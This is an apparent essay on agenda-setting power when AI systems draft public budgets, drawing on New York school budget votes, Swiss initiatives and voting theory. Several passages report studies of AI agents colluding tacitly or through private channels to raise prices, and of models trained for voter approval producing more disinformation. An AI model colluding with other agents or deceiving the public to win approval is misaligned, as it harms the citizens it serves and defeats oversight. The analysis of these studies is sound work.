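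With a tax freeze as the default, a school board has little to threaten voters with. In May 2026, districts proposed to raise their tax levies by 2.94 percent on average, according to NYSSBA's *Voters approve 96% of school district budgets* (2026), a report by the state's school boards association. If a majority of voters prefer that increase to none, and dislike paying too much as much as paying too little, the median voter's ideal increase is at least half the proposed one. The board can then have exceeded that ideal by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The true limit is looser, because a no vote also rules out new equipment and some repairs.

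Voters approved 633 of the 661 budgets that month. In June, 82 percent of the revotes passed, and only five districts ended up with contingency budgets, according to *New Yorkers back public schools in state’s budget revotes* (Belmont, 2026), published by the state teachers' union. In Lyndonville, one of the five, voters twice rejected the same $19,194,000 budget, according to *Lyndonville’s school budget voted down second time, forcing contingency budget* (Rivers, 2026). The contingency budget required cuts of $266,495, or about 1.4 percent, so residents could reject the proposal without risking the school.

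Romer and colleagues found little difference in spending between districts in 1970s New York that went on contingency budgets and those that did not. The setter model can explain this. Suppose the median voter in each of two districts wants to spend 50. In one, the contingency budget is 53, so the board can't pass anything higher and adopts the contingency budget. In the other, the contingency budget is 47, and the board can pass 53. Both districts spend 53, although voters approved the budget in only one.

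Saying no still has a downside. *Do School Budgets Matter?* (Lee and Polachek, 2014) uses data from 465 New York school districts to compare places where budgets narrowly passed with places where they narrowly failed. Defeat usually lowered spending per student. Higher spending reduced dropout rates but had limited effects on test scores.

A defeat also hurts the board. *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?* points out that a contingency budget becomes the base for the following year's proposal, which makes it harder to restore the programmes the district cut. A board that expects this has a reason to moderate its first offer.

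### Five default rules compared

The table applies five possible rules to the running example, with the median citizen at 50 and the drafter at 90. The default figures are illustrative. Deadlock here means policy stays the same even though most citizens want to change it.

| Default after a no vote | Default and outcome | Drafter's leverage | Citizens' safety | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
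| Existing policy, never adjusted | 40 gives 60; once it has decayed to 20, 80 | Grows as the policy goes out of date | Good at first, then weaker | Moderate, because the drafter can leave alone any policy it likes |
| Zero or expiry | 0 gives 90 | Very large for essential services | Poor, because services stop | Low, because citizens can rarely afford to refuse |
| Last year's level, adjusted for prices | 40 gives 60 | Moderate | Good, because services continue | High if last year's level was more than citizens wanted |
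| Fallback written by a citizens' body | 48 gives 52 | Small | Depends on the body's judgement | Low if the body reviews its fallback regularly |
| Last proposal citizens approved | 70 stays at 70 | The drafter can keep an old gain by proposing nothing | Fair, though citizens may have approved it under threat | High, because only the drafter can propose a cut |

The citizens' body does best in this example because its fallback is close to what the median citizen wants. If that fallback is within 5 points of the median citizen's preference, the final policy will be too, whether the drafter wants to spend too much or too little. For example, a drafter at 10 facing a fallback of 48 would have to leave policy at 48.

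But the fallback also restrains good drafters. The public-interest drafter, which judges 65 best, would have to settle for 52. The body that writes the fallback needs staff who can write a workable budget, because its text becomes law whenever citizens say no. If it borrowed the drafter's forecasts and cost estimates, it would probably repeat the drafter's mistakes.

### Defaults that decay

A default can get worse without anyone changing it. If costs rise by 4 percent a year, a default budget frozen at 40 will be worth only 20 in real terms after about 18 years, and the drafter at 90 can then pass 80 instead of 60. Josephine County's experience suggests that the effects can appear much sooner.

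Rules that involve no money also become outdated. A flood map may be accurate when a city adopts it and dangerous 20 years later, after the river has changed course. Citizens would then accept a new map with many faults, much as voters with a crumbling bridge would accept an extravagant replacement.

Adjusting the default for inflation prevents some of this, but it can also keep an excessive budget in place. Suppose citizens approved 80 last year because the alternative was 20, and the city then adopts a safety net that makes 80 the new default. A drafter that prefers 90 has no reason to propose a cut. If the city adjusts the default for inflation, spending stays at 80 in real terms. If the default is a fixed sum instead, its real value falls to 50 in about 12 years as costs rise.

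At that point, a fixed sum based on last year's budget would restrain the drafter fairly well. If citizens judge each vote separately and the drafter always proposes the most it can pass, an approved budget of 51 becomes a default of 49 a year later, and the drafter can again pass only 51. But a patient drafter could lose votes on purpose for about five years, until the default had fallen from 49 to 40, and then pass a budget of 60.

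Choosing how to adjust the default is therefore a policy decision too. Bus drivers' wages may rise faster than consumer prices, and a growing city needs more buses even if prices don't change. But an adjustment that is too generous lets the drafter spend more every year without asking anyone. Oregon's 6 percent formula may have had this effect in Portland, where the board seldom needed a vote.

### When the drafter can make the default worse

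A drafter that also runs the city's services could neglect the buses until citizens feel they can't afford to reject its plan. It could also choose which services would stop if citizens voted no.

Suppose three citizens vote on a plan that keeps every service but adds a project of the drafter's own, which costs each of them 3. The table gives the cost to each citizen if they reject the plan.

| Service the city would cut | A | B | C | Result |
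|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night buses | 5 | 5 | 0 | Passes, 2 to 1 |
| Library | 1 | 2 | 7 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Half of each | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Passes, 3 to 0 |

The total harm is 10 in every case, but the drafter's project passes only if the cuts hurt enough people. The drafter does best here when the cuts are shared equally, in which case A is indifferent and votes yes. Citizens would do better if the rules kept the total cuts small.

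New York's school boards have some of this power. They decide what counts as an "ordinary contingent expense", though residents can appeal to the state's education commissioner. In June 2026, News 12 New York reported officials' warning that another budget defeat could have ended sports and after-school programmes in one district. State law allows a contingency budget to include school sports, so the board would have had some choice about what to cut.

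Officials may also protect their own side of the budget. Nguyen-Hoang's *Fiscal effects of budget referendums* found that when New York gave residents of small city districts a vote on school budgets, the districts cut instructional spending but preserved administrative spending. State law now limits this in contingency budgets, where administration can't take a larger share than it took in the previous year's budget or in the budget voters last rejected, whichever is lower.

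Threats don't always work. Hillsboro started the 1987 school year without buses, two weeks before its levy vote, and parents complained of "blackmail". Voters rejected the levy anyway.

Using last year's budget as the default gives the drafter another way to manipulate it. Gresham and Oregon City had used supplementary funds to reduce their tax levies the year before the safety net began, so the amount they could levy without a vote under it was unusually low. They made these cuts before the new limits existed, but a drafter that knew the rule could do the same deliberately. It could pay for a budget of 60 with 20 in taxes and 40 from reserves. If the default counted only the taxes, it would be 20 the following year, and the drafter could pass a budget of 80. The default should therefore include everything the city spent on a service, whatever the source of the money.

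The drafter can also gain from delay. If it submits a budget just before the financial year begins, citizens have no time to demand another version. A rule that applies the default when a proposal is late would penalize a drafter whose target is 90 if the default were 40, but benefit it if the default were 70. Applying the citizens' fallback of 48 instead would discourage delay in both cases.

### Emergencies

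An emergency can make a sensible default dangerous. Suppose a flood raises the median citizen's ideal budget from 50 to 70 while the default stays at 40. The drafter could then pass 90, the budget it most prefers. If the rules automatically released 20 for urgent repairs, the default would rise to 60, and the drafter could pass only 80. New York's contingency budgets include a limited version of this rule, which lets districts pay for building work in an emergency.

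The larger risk is that the emergency budget of 90 becomes the new default, because the drafter could then keep it at 90 after the median citizen's ideal has returned to 50. The city could prevent this by making emergency budgets expire and restoring the earlier default of 40, which would limit the drafter to 60. Romer and Rosenthal's warning about sunset rules concerns programmes that expire to zero, so it doesn't apply to this kind of expiry.

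A city may sometimes need more time to vote. In July 2020, New York's governor allowed school districts with defeated budgets to vote again on 28 July, after the financial year had begun. These districts ran on contingency budgets in the meantime, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Summary of 2020-21 School District Budget Vote* (2020). A temporary default is safer if it has a fixed end date, because a drafter that favors it could otherwise keep postponing the vote.

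### Who should choose the default

Choosing a default would be easy if citizens agreed on which ones were bad. Romer and Rosenthal prove that if every citizen likes one default at least as much as another, a drafter that wants to spend as much as possible can't get more spending approved under the better default. Anyone who would vote for a proposal over the better default would also vote for it over the worse one.

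When citizens disagree, some may favour a default that works against them. Suppose the city asks its 101 citizens whether to raise the default from 20 to 40. If they think only about what would happen after a no vote, 70 favour the change and the 30 who want the least spending oppose it. If they foresee that the change would lower the drafter's budget from 80 to 60, 70 again favour it, but the 30 opponents are now those who want the most spending. Citizens with ideal points below 30 should therefore support the higher default, even though they prefer 20 to 40.

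Oregon's voters may have faced a similar problem in May 1989. The legislature proposed a higher default for school districts, in most cases a recent levy plus 6 percent. Voters rejected it by 59 percent to 41, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. Some may have underestimated how a higher default could restrain a school board. But the measure would also have raised property taxes in about a third of districts and let taxes grow by up to 6 percent a year without a vote, so opposing it could have been reasonable.

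These votes also suggest that citizens could approve the general rule, such as last year's service adjusted for costs, while an independent body calculates the figure each year before the drafter submits its proposal. The body would need to publish the figure in plain terms, because misunderstanding the default can hurt citizens as much as a bad default can.

The city might then review the rule itself about every five years. A longer interval would give the default more time to decay, while an annual review would make the default another yearly budget fight. The drafter could advise on the review, but others should also be able to propose changes, because a drafter that benefits from a low default would never propose raising it.

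## Competing drafters

A well-chosen default limits what a monopoly drafter can get voters to accept. A city could also end the monopoly by letting several drafters put proposals on the same ballot, but this may change nothing if they all have the same goals.

### What a second drafter changes

Suppose citizens choose among all the proposals and the default, and the winner is the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. The drafters care only about the final policy, and each may revise its proposal after seeing its rivals'. As before, the default is 20 and the median citizen wants 50.

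| Drafters' ideal points | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | The only alternative is the default |
| 90 and 90 | 80 | Neither drafter wants to offer less |
| 90 and 70 | 70 | The median citizen prefers 70 to anything higher |
| 90 and 30 | 50 | Each drafter can beat the other by moving closer to the median |

In the last case, if the first drafter proposes 80, the second can win with 30, which is closer to the 50 that the median citizen wants. The first can win the majority back with 69, the second can reply with 32, and they continue until both propose 50. A single opponent on the other side of the median is enough to bring the policy to 50, whereas ten drafters who all wanted 90 would still pass 80.

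The opponent must be free to compromise. If its instructions told it always to propose 30, the drafter at 90 could pass 69.

An opposing drafter also restrains one that has useful information. The public-interest drafter that judges 65 best would pass 65 if its only rival were at 90, but would have to lower its proposal to 50 if that rival were at 30.

Two drafters that both prefer a policy of 90 would compete if they also cared about winning. Suppose each would give up 10 points of policy to have its own proposal adopted, perhaps because its supplier's contract depends on it. If both propose 80, each has an even chance. A drafter that moves to 79 gives up 1 point of policy but raises its expected value from winning by 5 points. The same holds at every step down to 50. Competition would also push the approval-maximising drafter above the 21 it proposes when alone, because a rival could beat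 21 with 22.

Dividing money is different because there is no middle position for drafters to converge on. A rival can beat any split of 90 million among three districts by taking one district's share and giving the other two slightly more. The result may then depend on who revises last.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI advisers in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They imagine a doctor consulting several diagnostic systems, each biased towards one manufacturer's drugs. If every manufacturer has a system, the biases cancel out on average. They prove that, under certain conditions, competition serves the user about as well as a perfectly aligned AI would, provided that the user's aims are close to a weighted average of the advisers' aims. For example, 50 is a weighted average of 90 and 30 but not of 90 and 70. For a plan with two independent parts,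 it generally takes at least three drafters for a weighted average of their aims to match the median citizen's.

### Laboratory committees with two agenda setters

In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, Eavey (1987) tested competition between bureaus in three-person committees. Duplicating a bureau's functions was not enough alone to make the outcome more efficient. The result depended on both the number of agenda setters and how much they communicated with committee members. Based on the examples above, adding setters would matter only if the extra setters had different aims.

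In a later experiment, *Subcommittee Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1995) varied those aims for pairs of agenda setters who each controlled part of a committee's agenda. When both setters wanted outcomes far from the committee's preference, they had a clear incentive to cooperate. When one was closer to the committee, the more extreme setter was at a disadvantage in bargaining, much like the drafter at 90 facing a rival at 70.

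Drafters with opposing goals can still cooperate if they have two issues to trade. Suppose one drafter wants 90 for transport and 30 for policing, while the other wants the reverse, and each cares twice as much about the budget it wants to raise. Competition would set both budgets at 50, the median citizen's ideal. But if each drafter stops opposing the other's favourite budget, both budgets rise to 80. Each drafter then gets 30 points closer to its target on the budget it cares about more and 30 points further from its target on the other, so both prefer the trade. The median citizen ends up 30 points from their ideal on both budgets.

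In *Getting to the core*, Bottom, Eavey and Miller (1996) found a social norm that limits such deals. In groups with two agenda setters and two issues, people refused to join a coalition if it meant voting against the interests of their earlier partners, which made it harder for a setter to replace one set of partners with another. Citizens casting secret ballots have no such partners, and it is unclear whether AI drafters would follow the norm among themselves.

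### Competing on quality

In the models so far, rivals could win only by moving towards the median citizen. Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Competitive Policy Development*, also let them win by writing higher-quality proposals. People who disagree about how much to spend on buses may still agree that the timetable should work. In the model, quality takes effort to produce and is specific to one proposal, so voters can't take the good timetable from a proposal to spend 90 and combine it with a budget of 50.

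As a simplification, suppose one point of quality makes up for one point of distance from the median citizen's ideal. A monopoly drafter could then pass a budget of 90 instead of 80 by adding 10 points of quality, and the median citizen would be no better off than under the default. If a rival offers 50 with no added quality, a budget of 90 needs 40 points of quality to match it. With a rival, the median citizen therefore does at least as well as they would at 50.

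Hirsch and Shotts find that competition helps most when rivals want very different policies, because each then cares more about the result and works harder to win. In their later *Veto Players and Policy Development* (2025), extra moderate developers with the same costs don't take part. Both results suggest that drafters with opposed aims help more than a larger number of drafters.

In *Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship* (2013), Hirsch and Shotts find that when a contest is very uneven, one side almost always wins, but the decision-maker still benefits from the threat of competition. So a city could be making a mistake if it dismissed a drafter for losing every vote. Hirsch and Shotts also find that developers invest more in quality when it is easier to produce, though they take some of the benefit by moving policy towards their own aims. By making drafting easier, AI might have both effects.

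A rule requiring two-thirds approval would add veto players, because a proposal would need the consent of other citizens as well as the median one. With 101 citizens, an increase would need 68 votes, including that of the citizen who wants a budget of 33. That citizen's preferred budget is 13 points from the default and 17 from 50, so even a budget of 50 would need 4 points of quality to pass.

In the 2025 model, the effect of veto players depends on how extreme they are. Moderate veto players slightly discourage both sides from developing proposals. Somewhat extreme ones can lead the side that dislikes the status quo to write a moderate, high-quality proposal, while the other side does little or nothing. If the veto players are very extreme, neither side develops a proposal. An earlier version, *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (2015), finds that with only one developer, veto players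 do the most harm when they let it protect a status quo it likes.

### Shared mistakes

Drafters with opposed aims could still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A city that hired two suppliers could therefore get two nearly identical drafters.

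Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. With the measured correlation of 0.39, nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of models could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

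Mixing suppliers reduces shared errors only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that pairing different model families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the judgements.

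Their formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. Suppose two drafters each overlook a fifth of the flaws in a plan. If the correlation between their misses is 0.36, about 10 percent of the flaws get past both drafters. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to about 8 percent. If each drafter instead overlooked a tenth of the flaws, about 4 percent would get past both, even at the higher correlation.

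Choosing among drafts can't fix a flaw they all share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 leading models and finds some open-ended maths and coding problems that every model gets wrong, but almost no such multiple-choice questions. Writing policy is open-ended, so this limit probably applies. If every drafter wrongly treats the bridges as sound, competition may settle on 50 when informed citizens would want 65.

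Opposed roles can reveal mistakes even when both sides use the same model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of unfamiliar scientific claims. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which still left more than four in ten judgements wrong. Questioning a single AI advocate did not improve accuracy. Weaker AI models did not reliably benefit from the debates, so a city shouldn't assume that such a model could judge in the citizens' place.

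### Tacit collusion

Two drafters at 90 that both wanted to win could do well by staying at 80 and not undercutting each other. Economists call this tacit collusion when rivals do it without an agreement. Most of the evidence on AI collusion concerns prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models acting as sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own, and that seemingly harmless changes to their instructions greatly affected how far above that level the prices were.

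Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what weakens it.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted seller | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

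The number of competitors matters more here than in the drafting examples, because sellers all want high prices but also want to take customers from one another. But going from two sellers to three raised prices, and even four sellers can collude strongly. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using each provider's cheapest models. Four Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, compared with 72 percent for four Gemini sellers, 24 percent for four DeepSeek sellers, and none for four GPT sellers. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average, although a market with one of each model was less collusive than the average single-model market.

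Prices also depend on what the sellers can see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that models given their rivals' past prices could keep prices high against copies of themselves, while models given occasional summaries of their own profits moved towards competitive prices. A city would find it hard to limit drafters' information in this way, because ballot proposals are public and rivals need to see each other's drafts to respond to them.

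The city could at least stop drafters from exchanging private messages. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sellers that used a communication channel to raise prices together without being told to cooperate. The city might also avoid telling drafters which model their rivals use, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that information about similarity can induce cooperation. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of one model can often coordinate in two-player games even without messages, but much less reliably in larger teams.

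These sellers had hundreds of rounds to learn from each other, while a city sets one budget a year. Drafters with opposed aims also can't both gain from colluding if a single budget is the only issue, because any change that helps one hurts the other. The danger of collusion is greatest when drafters share an aim or can trade across several issues.

### Rivalry for approval

Competition can also make the Goodhart problem worse. In the earlier example, a drafter had 10 units of effort. Each unit put into appeal earned 2 approval points, each unit put into substance earned 1, and an own-goal drafter needed only 6 points to pass.

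If an opposed drafter enters, 6 points may no longer be enough, and each drafter has a reason to outscore the other until both spend all 10 units on appeal. Neither then has any effort left for its own aim, so the monopolist's advantage is gone, but citizens still get no substance. A public-interest drafter that spends all 10 units on substance scores 10 points and loses to a rival that spends 6 units on appeal. If citizens judged substance well enough for it to earn 3 points a unit, competition would lead both drafters to put all their effort into substance.

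El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, now old, on the campaign statements that simulated voters preferred. The trained models won about 53 to 54 percent of contests against their untrained versions. Disinformation rose by 25.4 percent on average, from roughly 5 or 6 percent of statements to 6 or 7 percent, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric rose by 9.8 percent on average.

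Competition between AI companies has not clearly made their models more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time. People in their experiment also found a more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But these people were using the chatbot to make their own decisions, so they had a reason to value good advice. Voters have less reason to work out which of two drafters is flattering them.

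### Choosing the drafters and the winner

If the transport department hires three suppliers and gives them the same brief, the city may end up with three drafters at 90. Separate bodies with opposed interests should therefore commission the drafters. For example, the governing and opposition groups on the council could each configure one, or the city could give one office a mandate to protect services and another to hold down taxes. Both drafters would need the same cost data. Unequal data weakened collusion between sellers, but a drafter without data on repair costs can't write a workable budget.

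Fixed mandates also have a drawback, because whoever writes them decides which disagreements reach the ballot. Two drafters told to argue about taxes and services may both neglect the drains, and unless citizens can make their own proposals, the subject may never come up.

With three or more drafts, the result can depend on the voting rule. Suppose the 101 citizens choose among the default of 20 and drafts of 27, 50 and 71.

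| Rule | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | 71 | 40, against 24 for the default, 22 for 50 and 15 for 27 |
| Runoff between the top two | 71 | 55 to 46 against the default |
| Most votes in separate yes-or-no votes against the default | 27 | 77, against 66 for 50 and 55 for 71 |
| Beats every other option head to head | 50 | 61 to 40 against 71, 62 to 39 against 27, 66 to 35 against the default |

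Only the last rule yields the median citizen's ideal. Citizens could rank the options on a single ballot, and officials could work out the head-to-head results from the rankings.

To rank drafts sensibly, citizens need to read them, or at least a fair account of how they differ. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to 100 words a turn, so a full debate of three rounds came to about 600 words. A city could ask each drafter for a similarly short statement of its main objection to each rival's plan. That would mean two objections for two drafts but 20 for five.

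A panel could reduce the reading by shortlisting drafts, but it would then have agenda-setting power of its own. If it left out the draft of 50, the draft of 71 would beat both the draft of 27 and the default head to head.

After a trial period, citizens could instead choose one drafter for several years. Collina and colleagues prove that when AIs compete to be the one a user selects, the user can also do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, if the candidates' aims surround the user's. Their model assumes that suppliers fix how their systems behave before the user chooses. A city would therefore have to stop the winner from changing its model or instructions without a new evaluation, because no other drafter could make proposals until the next contest.

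## Amendments and counter-proposals by citizens

Rival AI drafters may all neglect a subject that the bodies commissioning them don't care about. Citizens could raise it themselves if the rules let them put their own text to a vote. They could amend the drafter's proposal, submit a counter-proposal that appears beside it on the ballot, or start an initiative on a subject the drafter has not addressed.

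When the drafter likes the default, only an initiative helps citizens. With a default of 70, for example, the drafter at 90 makes no proposal, so citizens have nothing to amend or counter.

### When a threat is enough

Writing a text, collecting signatures and campaigning all take effort. Suppose the median citizen finds this effort worthwhile only if it brings policy more than 10 points closer to what they want, and the default is again 20. If the drafter at 90 proposes 80, the median citizen can put 50 on the ballot and win, which brings policy 30 points closer. But if the drafter proposes 60, a counter-proposal would bring policy only 10 points closer, so they let 60 pass. The drafter therefore proposes 60 instead of 80, and no counter-proposal appears.

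If the cost rises to 30, the median citizen gains nothing by challenging 80, so the drafter offers 80, as it would if citizens had only a veto.

If citizens can also start initiatives at a cost of k, the earlier formula gains one term:

|x* − m| = min(|s − m|, |q − m|, k).

With a default of 70 and a cost of 10, the drafter would propose a cut to 60 to prevent an initiative. If the default were close to 50, such as a fallback written by a citizens' body, citizens would have less need for the threat of an initiative.

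Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions applies here too. If nobody has submitted a counter-proposal for ten years, the procedure may be so easy to use that the drafter stays close to what the median citizen wants to avoid counter-proposals, or so difficult that nobody can use it.

Citizens other than the median one can also organise a challenge. A group that wants 20 can answer an offer of 80 by proposing 21, which the median citizen slightly prefers. Because this group can move policy further than the median citizen would want to, it has more to gain from a challenge, and the drafter has to make a lower offer to prevent one.

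| Cost of a counter-proposal | Drafter's offer if the median citizen would organise it | Drafter's offer if a group at 20 would organise it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 55 |
| 20 | 70 | 60 |
| 30 | 80 | 65 |
| 60 | 80 | 80 |

In a real city, residents near the median may each wait for somebody else to do the work. Groups that already have members, money and staff will find it easier to make a credible threat.

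### Open and closed rules

Under a closed rule, legislators vote on a bill as written, much as citizens with only a veto vote on the AI's draft. Under an open rule, legislators can propose amendments. They usually vote on the competing versions in pairs, then choose between the winner and the status quo.

In the running example, an open rule would let somebody amend 80 to 50, which would then beat the default of 20. The drafter would get 50 whatever it proposed. But an open rule would also cut the public-interest drafter's 65 to 50, even if citizens had overlooked the cost of bridge repairs.

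In the US House of Representatives, the Rules Committee proposes a separate rule for most major bills. Some rules are open, some are closed, and others allow only the amendments the committee has selected. Political scientists disagree about how far closed rules pull policy away from the median member. A majority of the House must approve each rule, and Keith Krehbiel has argued that members would not approve one that protected a bill they disliked. But members may support their party's rules out of loyalty.

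Comparing House bills passed under rules that allow amendments with those passed under rules that forbid them doesn't settle whether amendments make bills more moderate, because party leaders influence which rule each bill gets. If leaders allow amendments mainly on bills that already suit the median member, those bills will look moderate whether or not any amendment changed them. Citizens facing an AI with a proposal monopoly would be worse off than House members, since they would have no vote on whether to allow amendments.

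### The Swiss procedure

Swiss citizens can put their own text to a national vote, but only to change the constitution. According to ch.ch's official guide, *Popular initiative*, a committee of 7 to 27 voters writes the text and has 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures. The text must keep to one subject and respect binding international law, such as the ban on torture. Parliament may declare an initiative that breaks these rules invalid, but can't rewrite it. The Parliament Act, quoted in International IDEA's *Who decides the final ballot text*, requires valid initiatives to go to the vote "as they stand".

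The government and parliament can answer an initiative with a counter-proposal. A direct counter-proposal is a different constitutional article, which appears on the same ballot as the initiative unless the committee withdraws the initiative. An indirect counter-proposal is an ordinary law that takes effect if the committee withdraws the initiative or voters reject it, unless opponents defeat the law in a referendum. The committee can withdraw its initiative conditionally, so that the initiative can still go to a vote if the counter-proposal fails.

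With a direct counter-proposal, voters answer three questions: whether they accept the initiative, whether they accept the counter-proposal, and which they prefer if both pass. They may accept both. To pass, each text needs a majority of voters and of cantons, the states that make up Switzerland. If both pass but voters and cantons prefer different texts, officials add each text's percentage of voters to its percentage of cantons, and the higher total wins, according to the Swiss government's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal*. A text preferred by 55 percent of voters and 40 percent of cantons would lose by 95 to 105.

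Before 1987, voters could support only one of the options, which split the vote for change. Suppose the 101 citizens choose among a default of 20, a citizens' text of 50 and the drafter's text of 80. The default is the first choice of 35 citizens, the citizens' text is the first choice of 30, and the drafter's text is the first choice of 36. Neither text has a majority, so the default would stay under the old rule. Under the new rule, voters can support both texts. Both then beat the default, and the citizens' text wins the deciding question by 65 to 36.

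### A vote on cash

In 2021 a committee from the Swiss Freedom Movement, which feared state surveillance if cash disappeared, launched an initiative to protect notes and coins. Buchwalder (2026) reports in *L'argent liquide aura sa place* that the committee submitted more than 136,000 valid signatures in February 2023. The initiative would have required the state to ensure that enough notes or coins were always available and to hold a popular vote before replacing the franc with another currency.

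The government thought the initiative's wording was too imprecise. Its direct counter-proposal moved two existing legal provisions into the constitution, one making the franc the Swiss currency and the other making the National Bank responsible for supplying cash. Parliament recommended the counter-proposal over the initiative by 179 votes to 15 in one chamber and 44 to 1 in the other. The committee kept its initiative on the ballot, partly because the counter-proposal didn't mention notes and coins.

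Switzerland voted on 8 March 2026.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Accept the initiative? | 45.6% yes |
| Accept the counter-proposal? | 73.4% yes |
| Which should take effect if both pass? | Counter-proposal 62.6%, initiative 37.4% |

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Votation no 6823* (2026) reports 1,840,808 votes for the counter-proposal and 1,098,172 for the initiative on the deciding question, which asked voters which text they preferred if both passed. The question had no effect because the initiative failed. The separate votes on the two texts imply that at least about a fifth of voters said yes to both.

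gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,271 eligible voters, found broad agreement on protecting cash, but most people preferred the government's more moderate approach.

According to Swissinfo, the movement's leader, Richard Koller, still called the result a success because cash was now in the constitution. Counting only the initiatives that pass would miss this kind of influence. But Buchwalder describes both texts as symbolic, since neither would require shops to accept cash. A counter-proposal can therefore satisfy voters without changing much.

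An indirect counter-proposal went to the vote on the same day. Women in the liberal FDP had launched an initiative for fairer taxation, and parliament had answered with a law to tax spouses individually. Opponents forced a referendum on the law, and 54.3 percent of voters approved it.

### Who gets the last word

In both Swiss cases, the authorities responded to the citizens' proposal with one of their own. Whoever proposes second has an advantage because they can see the first proposal and offer something slightly closer to the median citizen's ideal. If that ideal is 50 and citizens propose 40, a drafter who wants 90 can propose 59 and win. Citizens can prevent this only by proposing exactly what the median citizen wants, and an AI with good polling may estimate that figure more accurately than they can.

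The city could let citizens answer the AI's draft with a counter-proposal. The Swiss canton of Bern has had a similar procedure since 1993, which Bochsler (2009) describes in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*. When parliament passes a law, 10,000 of the canton's roughly 700,000 voters can put an alternative to it on the ballot. Voters then compare each text with the status quo and also choose between the two texts. Zurich and Nidwalden later adopted similar procedures.

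Citizens' texts can do well under these rules. In February 2011, a citizens' text on vehicle tax beat parliament's by 165,977 votes to 165,614 on the deciding question, according to a court judgment published by Omnilex. A court ordered a recount because the result was close. The canton repeated the whole vote in September 2012, according to the University of Fribourg (2012).

An AI drafter would have to publish its proposal first and then leave it unchanged while citizens collected signatures. Otherwise it could revise the proposal within minutes of seeing a citizens' text and regain the last word. But a drafter that served the public interest then couldn't adopt a good idea from a counter-proposal, so the rules might let it withdraw its own text in favour of the citizens' text.

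### Propose or vote

*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) describes a procedure that needs no permanent drafter. Each person must choose between making a proposal and voting. If only one person proposes, that proposal takes effect automatically. If several do, a random draw selects two proposals, and those who chose to vote decide between them. If nobody proposes, the basic version adopts the ideal policy of a randomly chosen person.

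Gersbach shows that with an odd number of citizens, there is an equilibrium in which only the median citizen proposes. Among the 101 citizens, the one at 50 would propose 50, which would take effect without a vote. Nobody else would gain by proposing, because any other proposal would lose to 50. The median citizen wouldn't gain by staying silent either, since a random policy would probably be worse for them.

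An even number of people can produce a worse equilibrium. In an example adapted from Gersbach, four people want 46, 47, 53 and 54. The two at the ends propose their own ideals, the two in the middle split their votes, and a coin toss decides. If the person at 46 stopped proposing, 54 would win automatically. If the person at 47 made a proposal, the person at 53 would be the only voter left, and they prefer 54 to anything below 52. So nobody has a reason to change strategy.

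To prevent this, Gersbach adds an artificial voter, which he calls an AI voter, whenever the number of people is even. He also replaces the single vote with a series of votes between pairs of proposals until one remains. The only equilibrium is then the one in which the median citizen proposes. This reverses the roles in government by an AI drafter, since citizens make the proposals and the AI only votes.

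The theory assumes that policy varies along one dimension and that everyone's ideal point is public. In a large city, few people would know that they were the median citizen. Giving up one vote among half a million also sacrifices very little, so many people might make proposals. The random draw would still limit how far the policy is from the median on average. If the city received one proposal at each whole number from 0 to 100 and drew two, the winner would be about 17 points from the median on average. A drafter with a proposal monopoly and a default of 20 gets a policy 30 points away.

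### When majorities go round in circles

Letting citizens propose alternatives works less well when a policy has several parts. In the earlier example, the drafter won by giving two of three districts 31 million each and keeping 28 million for its own project. Citizens could defeat this with a plan that gave those two districts 45 million each. That would stop the drafter from taking money for its project, but the third district would still get nothing. The same plan would also defeat a public-interest drafter's proposal to give each district 30 million.

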